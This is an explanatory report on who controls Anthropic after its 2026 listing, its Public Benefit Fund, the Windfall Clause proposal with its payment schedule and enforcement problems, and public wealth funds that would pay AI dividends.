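The trust has the right to fill a majority of the board's seats, but when one is empty, its directors may not be a majority of those serving. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and by October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. The two Amodeis and Razavi, voting together, could therefore have outvoted all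 the trust's directors at that time. The prospectus says that the trust's directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members", and an empty seat still counts as authorised.

### The current trustees

The trust also had a vacancy. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees that October: Shah, Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat had been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

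Cuéllar's move shows that trustees can have a financial interest in the company even though they are not allowed to own shares. A trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar behaved that way, but a rule making trustees wait a few years before joining the company would remove the doubt.

The trust's expertise has also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields, but none of the four built their reputation in it. Shah works in global health, Fontaine in foreign policy, Bernanke in economics and Stubbs in physics. They are well qualified to notice that a company is ignoring its own procedures, but they would have to rely on Anthropic's researchers or outside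 advisers to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

### One share with 50.1% of the vote

A single Class F share gives the founders their majority of the general vote. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The public therefore has at most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares it buys. Anthropic warned in its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, that buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. According to Anthropic, investors nevertheless paid $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for Class N shares, which have no general vote.

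All seven founders belong to Founder LLC, which acts by majority, so four of them can decide how to vote the share. If there is no majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so in effect the public decides. The founders' power does not depend on how much stock they keep. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

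Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. Public shareholders would then fill the three seats that the founders control now, and the board would divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. According to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, companies once used such staggered boards to stop hostile takeovers, because a buyer must win at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Class T has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to run it after them.

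### Who can overrule whom

If Anthropic's trustees believed the company was about to release a dangerous model, they could not forbid the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points to language in the filing that denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. OpenAI's foundation has a committee that can halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees would have to go through the board. They could remove any of their directors who supported the release and elect replacements. With all four of the trust's seats filled, its directors could outvote the other three and stop the release or dismiss the chief executive.

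The founders could not reverse this on their own, because Class F does not vote on the trust's seats. But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them.

Under Delaware law, selling the company through a merger or changing its charter generally requires approval from the board and then from the stockholders. The trust's directors could refuse approval in the board vote, and the founders could refuse it in the stockholder vote.

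| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four directors | The trust, though one seat can go to an employee vote | The founders and employees together |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders | Nobody else, while Class F lasts |
| Choosing the chief executive | The board | The trust, by replacing its directors |
| Releasing a model | Management, under the board's supervision | A majority of the board |
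| Merging or changing the charter | The board, then the stockholders | The trust's directors, or the founders |

The founders have a majority of the general vote, and the trust has a majority of the board's seats. Popular AI warns against adding these powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. The founders and the trust can each block the other on some questions, and public stockholders usually cannot stop either.

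Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's listing rules because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL. A controlled company may skip some of the usual safeguards, including an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its leaders, on its nominating committee, even though the trust behind the exemption was created to check the company's leaders.

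### Is the trust powerless?

The main reason for suspicion is a set of "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in its 2023 announcement. They would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not say how large it was. Anthropic expected the trustees to make most changes to the trust by agreement with either the board or the other stockholders.

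The trust's power depends heavily on how much of the stock is needed to abolish it. Suppose the threshold were two-thirds, and the founders and a few large investors held that much. The trustees could elect a majority of the board, but those stockholders could abolish the trust if the trustees used that majority against them. If the threshold were 95%, almost any investor with a moderate stake could block abolition by refusing to vote for it.

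In October 2026, loops searched Anthropic's charter for an override and found none. The charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret, and called on Anthropic to publish it. Two weeks later Bilanz also complained that the terms were undisclosed.

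Anthropic has since published the agreement. It made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October, and Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the filing's 33 exhibits. That answers most of the complaint about secrecy. But loops had also asked for a voting agreement that the trust appeared to have signed, because it might commit the trustees to electing particular directors. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement.

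The complaint about power remains. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees have a way around the trustees. That should reassure people who worry that investors will push Anthropic to put profit first, because neither large investors nor ordinary buyers can take over the board by buying more stock. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares with no general vote, and ordinary buyers have a minority of the votes.

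It is much less reassuring if the worry is that the founders will make a mistake. The trust is there to check their judgement, but they could remove that check if the staff agreed. Employees might agree because they have money at stake and loyalties to their colleagues. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Their only leverage was a threat to resign, whereas Anthropic's employees would also have votes. But if the founders seemed to be abandoning safety, employees who had joined because of it might refuse to help them.

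One argument for keeping an override is that, without one, a handful of people who choose their own successors would permanently control the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and nobody could correct them if they turned out to be foolish or corrupt. Anthropic itself argued that an arrangement like this is rarely right the first time. But an override that also required outsiders' approval would allow corrections without leaving the decision to insiders alone.

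The filing also covers the possibility that Class T ends up with someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but those rules are a weak safeguard because they give directors a lot of discretion. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly", according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

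### The Public Benefit Fund

The trust cannot share Anthropic's profits with anyone, because its Class T shares carry no income. Even if the company earned trillions of dollars, the trust would receive nothing. The promise to share profits comes from the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026, eight days before it published its prospectus.

Anthropic gave the fund 846,840,960 Class N shares, or 5% of the company. At the offer price of $83, they are worth about $70.3 billion, or roughly $8.50 for each person alive. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when an unaffiliated owner receives them. A hospital given some of these shares would therefore get votes, but they would be part of the 49.9% of votes held by the public.

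Kahn mentions workers who have lost their jobs to automation as possible recipients of direct payments. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, and said the pace of progress might call for "bolder approaches". It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pay dividends, so the fund cannot rely on them for income and will have to sell shares or give them away.

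The fund's stake may now be about 4.6% rather than 5%. If 846,840,960 shares were exactly 5% of the company, it had about 16.9 billion shares in total. Anthropic then sold 1.1 billion new shares to the public and 313 million to business partners, which reduced the fund's percentage unless the original count already included them.

### How the fund could grow

The board may add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises by 50%. Anthropic's announcement described this as a 50% rise in "the company's value" above an unstated baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, the first three thresholds would be $124.50, $186.75 and $280.13.

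Each step adds a little less than two percentage points, because the new shares also increase the total. Suppose there are 100 shares and the fund has 5. A 2% addition gives it 7 out of 102, which is 6.9%. The rest of the stockholders start with 95%, and every addition divides their portion by 1.02. After *n* steps, the fund's stake is therefore

1 − 0.95 / 1.02ⁿ.

The table assumes that the board adds the full 2% each time and that Anthropic issues no other shares. It also leaves out the small fall in share price that giving away new stock should cause.

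| Share price | Fund's stake | Value of the fund | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | 5.0% | $70 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| $124.50 | 6.9% | $148 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| $186.75 | 8.7% | $286 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| $280.13 | 10.5% | $528 billion | $5.0 trillion |

Over the three steps, the company gains about $3.6 trillion in value, and about an eighth of that goes to the fund. The cost to other stockholders is modest. An investor whose holding had grown from $100 to $150 would give up about $3 at the first step.

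The stake grows slowly after that. To match the 26% stake that OpenAI's foundation received in 2025, the fund would need 13 steps and a share price almost 195 times the offer price. Anthropic would then be worth about $350 trillion, roughly three times the world's annual output.

Anthropic is likely to issue other shares. By Mowshowitz's count, it has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, and he expects it to need more. If it issued 10% more shares before the first step, the fund would hold about 6.4% after that step instead of 6.9%. If the listing has already reduced the fund to 4.6%, every later figure in the table is about 0.4 percentage points too high.

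The most important uncertainty is whether the board will add anything to the fund, since it does not have to. Without additions, the fund's original shares would be worth about $237 billion at a price of $280.13. More than half of the $528 billion in the last row therefore depends on three decisions by the directors.

### A fund that Anthropic owns

The fund is a limited liability company, and Anthropic is its only owner. Until Anthropic adopts a governance structure for the fund, the company's board decides what it pays out. The commitment does not set a minimum, so the board can decide to pay very little.

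If Anthropic had given the shares to an independent charity, it could not have taken them back, and a state attorney general could have stepped in if the charity misused them. US law would also require a private foundation with $70 billion to pay out around $3.5 billion a year. A company that puts its shares in a fund it owns has set them aside, but it still controls them until the fund sells them and gives away the proceeds, or transfers them to someone else.

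The people Anthropic mentions as possible recipients, such as displaced workers, have no claim on the fund, because they do not own it and Anthropic has not promised a payment to any particular person. Stockholders can sue directors, but most stockholders would be better off if the fund spent less.

The courts are unlikely to help either. Delaware law protects a public benefit corporation's directors when they balance profit against the public good, as long as they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and do not choose something no sensible person would approve. In July 2026 a Delaware court applied this protection for the first time to a change of control at such a company, MPower Financing, which two of its largest lenders had taken over. The court dismissed the stockholders' complaint and held that the directors had no duty to get the highest possible price, according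 to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026).

The ruling would help Anthropic's directors if a stockholder complained that they had given too much away. It would probably also protect them if they decided that the money was better spent on keeping Anthropic competitive than on the fund.

Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. US charities can make grants to other nonprofits fairly easily, but they face more restrictions on paying individuals who are not poor or in distress, and a worker who has lost a good job to AI may be neither. Keeping the options open makes sense because nobody knows yet what kind of help will be needed.

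But Anthropic doesn't need to keep the shares for the giving to be flexible. It could put the same LLC under independent trustees, who could make all the same kinds of payment. Owning the fund itself also lets Anthropic delay, spend the money on projects that help its own business, or do nothing.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could provide some protection. It does not control the fund's money, but it elects most of the board that does. The trustees could replace directors they thought were neglecting the fund. They own no stock, so they would not lose money if the fund spent more. But they have a duty to weigh the stockholders' financial interests, and they could decide that other matters were more urgent.

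### What the founders and employees have pledged

Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg. Fortune (2026), earlier in the year, and ABC News both reported the pledge as 80% of their wealth. The difference is probably small for now, because nearly all of a founder's wealth is likely to be in Anthropic shares. It could matter later if a founder sold shares and made a second fortune elsewhere.

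The founders' pledge is worth more than the fund. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Giving away the pledged four-fifths, about $16 billion, would leave each founder with about $4 billion. The pledges of all seven founders total roughly $112 billion. Adding the fund's shares brings the total to around $182 billion, or about 12% of the company if the listing raised the share count above 16.9 billion.

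The founders would be giving away their own shares, while the fund's shares reduce every stockholder's portion of the company, including the portions of people who bought in November. The founders also decide when to give and to whom, and a pledge alone does not entitle anyone to receive their shares.

Employees can give too, and Anthropic matches their donations. Rijo lists a donation-matching contract among the exhibits, next to the severance and equity plans. It is easier to hold the company to a match than to a general promise of public benefit, because a match depends on a specific action by an employee. If Anthropic pays its part in new shares, the other stockholders share the cost. But the employees choose the causes, so a few thousand well-paid people decide where the money goes.

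The founders would keep control after all of this giving, because Class F keeps its 50.1% regardless of how much they own. In some cases, the charity may not get the votes attached to donated shares. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits, which let Dario Amodei vote the Anthropic shares of two charities. Those votes make little difference while the founders agree. They would matter more if the founders were deadlocked, because Class F then follows the split among Class A holders, or if Class F no longer existed.

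## What does the Windfall Clause commit a company to, and could it be enforced?

A company that signed the Windfall Clause would be bound by contract to give away a rising share of its profits once they passed set fractions of the world's economic output. It would sign years before it had such large profits, and its owners would keep control of the company. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, can decide how much, if anything, to add to the Public Benefit Fund.

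The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, and researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI developed it. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues set out the full version in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), with a payment schedule, a legal analysis and a long list of objections. They presented it as worth investigating but were not sure that companies should adopt it.

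### The schedule

The payment depends on a company's profit before income tax as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of every country in a year. A body such as the World Bank would supply the estimate of gross world product. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The dollar figures here assume a gross world product of $120 trillion.

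| Profit as a share of world output | Slice of profit | Portion of the slice owed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Everything over $12 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration. The 1% rate is roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate. Only profits above 1% of world output count as a windfall. The clause includes small payments below that level partly for legal reasons, because a company that has been paying for years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound. These payments would also give the recipients practice handling the money before the sums became huge.

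Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, had net income of $65.3 billion in a single quarter, the news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026. Four such quarters would come to $261 billion, or about 0.22% of world output. Nvidia would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $141 billion, which is about $1.4 billion. (Net income is what remains after tax. If tax took a sixth of the profit, the pre-tax figure would be $313 billion and the payment about $1.9 billion.)

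Now take a company that earns 5% of world output, or $6 trillion a year. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $120 billion
- 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion
- 20% of the remaining $4.8 trillion, which is $960 billion

The total is about $971 billion, or roughly $118 for each person alive. The company would keep 84% of its pre-tax profit, minus taxes.

| Profit as a share of world output | Annual profit | Owed under the clause | Portion of all profit |
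|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (Nvidia) | $261 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 34% |

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above the first threshold, 0.1% of world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06%. Nvidia is now well past the first threshold but would need to earn more than four and a half times as much to reach the 20% bracket.

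The brackets apply to each company separately, so the amount owed depends heavily on how concentrated the profits are. One company with profits equal to 9% of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion a year. Ten companies with profits of 0.9% each would make the same total profit but together owe about $96 billion, a twentieth as much. The proposal was a response to the fear that one or two companies would dominate AI. It would do very little for people who lost their wages to a competitive AI industry.

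The thresholds also rise with the economy. If AI doubled world output to $240 trillion, a company with $6 trillion in profit would owe $742 billion instead of $971 billion. A company that spends all its revenue on salaries and rented computing power reports no profit, so it would owe nothing however valuable it became. Buying computers would reduce its profit more slowly, because accountants spread the cost over several years. O'Keefe and colleagues considered using a company's market value instead, as Anthropic does in a way with its share-price steps. Managers would find it harder to hold down market value than profit without upsetting shareholders, but the company could owe cash in a year when it made no profit.

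### Why sign early?

A promise to pay hundreds of billions of dollars is cheap if the company will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year, based on the OECD's forecast of world output. They discounted the payments at 10% a year, because money due decades from now is worth much less than money today. The endless series of payments was then worth about $65 billion, and multiplying by the 1% chance gave an expected cost of $649 million.

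The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same dollars. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison in *The Windfall Clause*, an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, and concluded that the clause would cost only about 60% more than the leading corporate philanthropy. This makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because it compares the $649 million cost of the whole, permanent commitment with a single year of Gilead's giving.

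The company would get something in return before it had to pay. Customers, governments and the researchers it wanted to hire might think better of it. One study that the 2020 report cites found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. A foreign government might also hesitate to seize a company that had promised that country's citizens a share. If a windfall did arrive alongside mass unemployment, voters would probably demand heavy taxes, so a company that signed might be giving up money it would have lost to taxes anyway.

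Signing becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely. If the same company had a 20% chance of reaching the same profit in ten years, with everything else unchanged, the expected cost would be about $340 billion, more than 500 times the original figure. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive. They also accepted that, if directors do their duty to shareholders, a company's willingness to sign suggests that it doesn't expect a windfall soon. The companies most likely to earn a windfall, whose signatures matter most, therefore have the strongest financial reason to refuse.

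Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, were more hopeful about timing. They added the clause to a mathematical model of companies racing to build an AI system that could bring its developers enormous benefits but also do society grave harm. A clause can make such a race less dangerous by reducing both the profit from winning and the harm to a company from losing. When every company's capabilities were public, the range of clauses worth joining was often wider than when companies had to decide early, with less information. Even where the incentive weakened, companies were still likely to want to join, so the model gives some reason to think that an early signatory would not regret it. However, companies in the model learn how they compare with their rivals while the race is still on, and a company that has already won has much less to gain from everyone's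 restraint.

### May directors agree to it?

Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware may give away its money only in reasonable amounts and in the company's interests. Courts rarely second-guess them, because under the business judgment rule a judge defers to decisions that directors made carefully and without a personal stake.

Delaware judges rely partly on the federal tax code to decide whether a company's gift is reasonable. The code lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. The only Delaware case O'Keefe and colleagues found on the size of gifts, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, concerned donations to a museum. One side valued them at 7% of the company's net income and the other at between 15% and 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the gifts without deciding which figure was right.

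A company earning 5% of world output would owe 16% of its profit under the clause, and one earning 20% would owe about a third. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the decision to sign by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, even if the eventual payments look like unreasonable gifts. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005, investors valued Facebook at $100 million. Later that year, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. No board could have defended paying that much in cash, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

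The comparison works best for a company with a remote chance of a windfall. If a company's own forecasts showed a good chance of one, directors who signed today would be giving away something already worth a great deal. But the 2020 analysis was about ordinary corporations. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors would have more room to agree.

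### The contract and who could sue

The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, the body that receives and distributes the money. Courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift, because each side of a contract is expected to provide something, known as consideration. The distributor could provide it by agreeing to set up programmes and publicise the company's generosity. If it provided nothing, American courts might still enforce the promise, since they have long been lenient about pledges to charities. Courts in California and New York are stricter and require evidence that somebody acted on the pledge.

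If the company failed to pay, the distributor could sue it. Shareholders might sue to stop a payment, but Delaware generally allows only three years for such claims, and that period would start when the company signed. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a dispute over a ten-year contract to charter ships, the court treated the signing as the alleged wrong and refused to count each later payment as a new one. A company that signed long before its windfall would therefore be fairly safe from shareholder suits when the large payments began. Shareholders who sued late would also have to persuade the court to take money from a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

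The public's right to sue would depend on the legal arrangements the company and the distributor had made. If the distributor were a trust for everyone alive, people could sue to hold the trustees to their duties. If it were an ordinary charity, usually only a state attorney general, who has little incentive to do so, could sue its managers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside party a contractual right to monitor and sue the managers. These rights are all against the distributor, so the public would still depend on the distributor to make the company pay.

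### Moving the profits elsewhere

A company that owed a trillion dollars would try hard to avoid having any profit. Some of the obvious tricks can be countered. If the company moved profits to a subsidiary or a parent company, the clause could count the profits of the whole group. Multinationals escape some taxes by keeping earnings abroad, but a contract can cover profits wherever a company earns them. Paying everything out to shareholders first would break the law, because a company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends.

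A company might also sell its AI to a buyer that had not signed, but the sale price is itself profit, so the clause would take its portion of that too. If the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause would leave the shareholders with $1 trillion of that, selling for less than $3 trillion would leave them with less than $1 trillion. On the illustrative schedule a sale could be even worse for them, because all the profit would arrive at once. A company earning 2% of world output a year would owe about 10% of its profit. If it sold ten years of those profits for their full value in a single year, it would owe 34%.

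This answer assumes that the buyer pays what the technology is worth. John Bridge, who was a law student when he wrote *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem*, describes a sale that avoids the clause. A majority shareholder in a signatory company privately believes that one of its business units has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, and hardly anyone else agrees. The shareholder makes the signatory exchange the unit for shares in a second company, which hasn't signed the clause, and distribute those shares to the signatory's shareholders. Those shareholders still own a large part of the unit, but the signatory never records a windfall.

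To undo the sale in an English court, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth and that this was enough to trigger the clause, that the seller deliberately or negligently broke its obligations, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. Lenders deal with similar risks by restricting what borrowers may do with their assets, and a Windfall Clause could likewise require anyone who buys the company's models to sign the clause too. But a court would be reluctant to take the models away from a buyer who had paid for them in good faith.

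### Breaking the contract

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike criticized the clause in 2020, in a piece O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profit that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape a single year's payment. Somebody has to write the contract now, perhaps on a budget of $10 million, and it must survive a legal challenge with a million times as much money behind it. Leike doubted that any court had seen such an uneven contest. In the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners over a leaflet, the company reportedly spent several million dollars and the defendants about £30,000, a ratio below 1,000 to 1.

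Leike said he made up his numbers, and they are too high for the illustrative schedule. A company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend five times that on lawyers. Even if it spent only the $2 trillion, the ratio would still be about 200,000 to 1. But one commenter pointed out that a trillion dollars of legal work isn't a thousand times as persuasive as a billion. The people due to receive the money would also have a reason to pay for lawyers. In the discussion below Leike's critique, O'Keefe recommended a small number of recipients, because millions of separate claimants would struggle to organise a lawsuit. He also wanted the company to pay the legal costs of anyone enforcing the clause. His preferred safeguard was to turn the promise into a security, a financial asset that its holder can enforce much like a bond.

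Bridge worried more about what the distributor would get if it won. When somebody breaks a contract, an English court normally awards damages, enough money to put the other side where it would have been if the contract had been kept. If the loss depends on future events, the court estimates the chances and ignores any that are no more than "remote speculation".

Suppose the payments would be worth $1 trillion if the windfall came, and the company privately puts the odds at 50%. Keeping the contract would cost it $500 billion on average. If it breaks the contract now and the judge puts the odds at 1%, the company pays $10 billion in damages. If the judge thinks a windfall is far-fetched, the company pays nothing. Lawyers use the term "efficient breach" for breaking a contract because the damages cost less than keeping it.

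The risk that the clause can't be enforced is greatest just before the windfall, when a judge could still call the profits speculative. That objection no longer applies once the company has earned them, and Bridge expected no such difficulty in recovering overdue payments.

A court can also order a company to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. But English courts tend to refuse if money would be an adequate substitute, so they may well refuse when the promise is to pay money. They also refuse if the other side gave nothing in return, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer. Bridge's most promising proposal was for the company to commit to giving shares of a special class instead of cash. English courts regard some shares as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand them over. The 2020 report had already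 suggested a similar arrangement, in which a nonprofit would hold bonds that turned into stock if the company reached windfall profits.

Bridge's other proposals also have weaknesses. A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could estimate the odds of a windfall, but the company would want sceptics on the panel. The two sides could agree in advance that a windfall was a realistic prospect, but a court might strike that out as a disguised penalty. Bridge shelved the project in 2023, before any practising barrister had tested his conclusions, and he thought there was a good chance he had made mistakes.

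His analysis is compatible with the more optimistic view of Delaware law, because a court that would let a company pay voluntarily might still decline to make an unwilling company pay in full.

All of this assumes that courts still work. A company earning several percent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth, and it might bribe or threaten the judges. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing courts in stable countries and giving the distributor part-ownership of the company. They would also give the distributor access to any AI that could help the company in litigation. (If the company refused to provide it, the distributor would have to go to court without it.)

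The company and the distributor can normally change their contract by agreement, so a company with friends among the distributor's managers could negotiate a smaller payment without breaking the contract.

### The handicap against companies that don't sign

An investor choosing between two equally promising AI companies will prefer the one that can keep its windfall. If the clause makes it harder to raise money, careful companies that sign it could lose to careless ones.

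The 2020 report's answer is to pay the distributor in non-voting shares or in rights to acquire them. When the company needed money, it could sell new investors shares whose claim on the windfall ranks ahead of the distributor's, so the clause would cost those investors little. But each sale would put more investors ahead of the public, and a company that raised enough this way could keep to the contract and still leave the distributor with very little. O'Keefe and colleagues admitted that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created perverse incentives.

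The handicap would be small while a windfall looked remote, for the same reason that the clause would be cheap to sign. It would disappear if all the leading companies, some of which are Chinese, signed together. O'Keefe and colleagues found that Chinese company law encourages corporate giving, though they stressed that none of them was an expert in that law.

### Who would hand out the money?

The 2020 report outlines three bodies that could distribute the money. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants wherever they would do the most good. A Windfall Trust, alone among the three, would hold the money for all living people as equal beneficiaries. An AI for Good Fund would pay for teams using AI on problems such as disease and poverty.

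The pseudonymous writer Larks, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), argued that in practice a company's managers would direct the money. Without the clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company has 10% of the profits to spend. If the clause took half of all profits, they would have 5% to spend on themselves and could also choose which causes received the 50% given away. Someone who is already rich might well prefer the second arrangement. Winning the AI race would then be worth more to them, and they would be more afraid of losing it to a rival with different politics, so the clause would speed up the race it was meant to slow down.

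A commenter objected that all three of the report's sketches put the money beyond the developer's control. Larks replied that no company known to have made this kind of promise had set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of say in designing one. Naming the same recipients in every company's contract from the start would solve most of the problem, because the money would go to them whichever company won.

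The most common objection is that governments should tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax would often be more legitimate, and that companies might be more likely to pay it. Their main argument for a contract is that it works across borders, whereas a tax on an American company would mostly benefit Americans. Seger and colleagues present the clause as a middle way, in case taxes prove too weak to handle the monopoly profits of a few AI companies.

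A company could owe both tax and a Windfall Clause payment on the same profit. The draft clause applies to profit before tax, and US law limits how much a company can deduct for donations. Larks noticed that the two could therefore add up to more than 100% of additional profit. If a government taxed profits at 60% with no deduction, a company in the clause's top bracket, where the rate is 50%, would owe $1.10 on every additional dollar. Basing the clause on profit after tax would fix this flaw. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggested letting a well-designed global tax replace the payment, with an independent body to decide whether a given tax qualified.

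### What has happened since

No AI company has announced signing a Windfall Clause. OpenAI helped pay for the 2020 report, which listed an OpenAI contact address for O'Keefe. The report described OpenAI's profit cap as a similar model, but OpenAI has since abolished the cap without adopting the clause. Anthropic committed shares instead, and its fund has held them since 2026. By contrast, under the illustrative schedule, Anthropic would owe nothing until it earned more than about $120 billion a year.

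The Windfall Trust became a real organisation, though a different one from the sketch. It began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The plan was to build an institution that would pay an income to the most economically vulnerable people first, then expand until everyone on Earth had a minimum income. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the assets would belong to all of humanity, and the minimum would rise over time. In late 2024 the project was becoming a separate nonprofit.

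The Windfall Trust now works mainly with governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. Brown is the trust's founder and chief executive. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* promises tools to help governments assess scenarios and design their responses, and OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* lists the trust's national working groups among policy projects.

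Some researchers have moved away from the clause because it acts so late. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that sharing profits after a few developers have become dominant may not be enough to include everyone else, economically or politically. It favours predistribution, spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI before the gains become concentrated. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*, a Windfall Trust essay, keeps the original idea of paying everyone and argues for planning a global dividend system now.

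## How would a public fund holding AI shares pay a dividend to everyone?

A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets for a population. If it owned AI shares, it could use the returns to pay an AI dividend, a regular payment to individuals, without waiting for any company to earn a windfall. Norway and Alaska have large public funds, but they built them on oil that belonged to the state. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so the government would have to buy the shares, accept them as a gift or take them as a tax. American proposals range from voluntary gifts of a few percent of a company's shares to a compulsory transfer of half the shares in every large AI company.

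### How the fund gets its shares

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value, in dollars. Companies could issue new shares to pay the tax, so they would need no cash. Altman preferred this tax on companies to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad.

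Because the tax would apply every year, shareholders who bought no more stock would go from owning all of a company to owning about 78% after ten years and half after about 28. Altman wanted to phase the tax in, reaching the full rate only once the economy had grown by 50%. He also pointed out a flaw in the tax, which is that a company could shrink its future bills by paying cash to its shareholders instead of investing it, because the cash would no longer count towards its market value.

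U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take half the stock at once through a tax that companies can pay only in newly issued shares. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The stake held by the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, would fall from 26% to 13%.

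The tax would apply to companies with yearly revenue above $200 million from large AI models, data centres, AI chips and related equipment, or advanced robotics. It would reach well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

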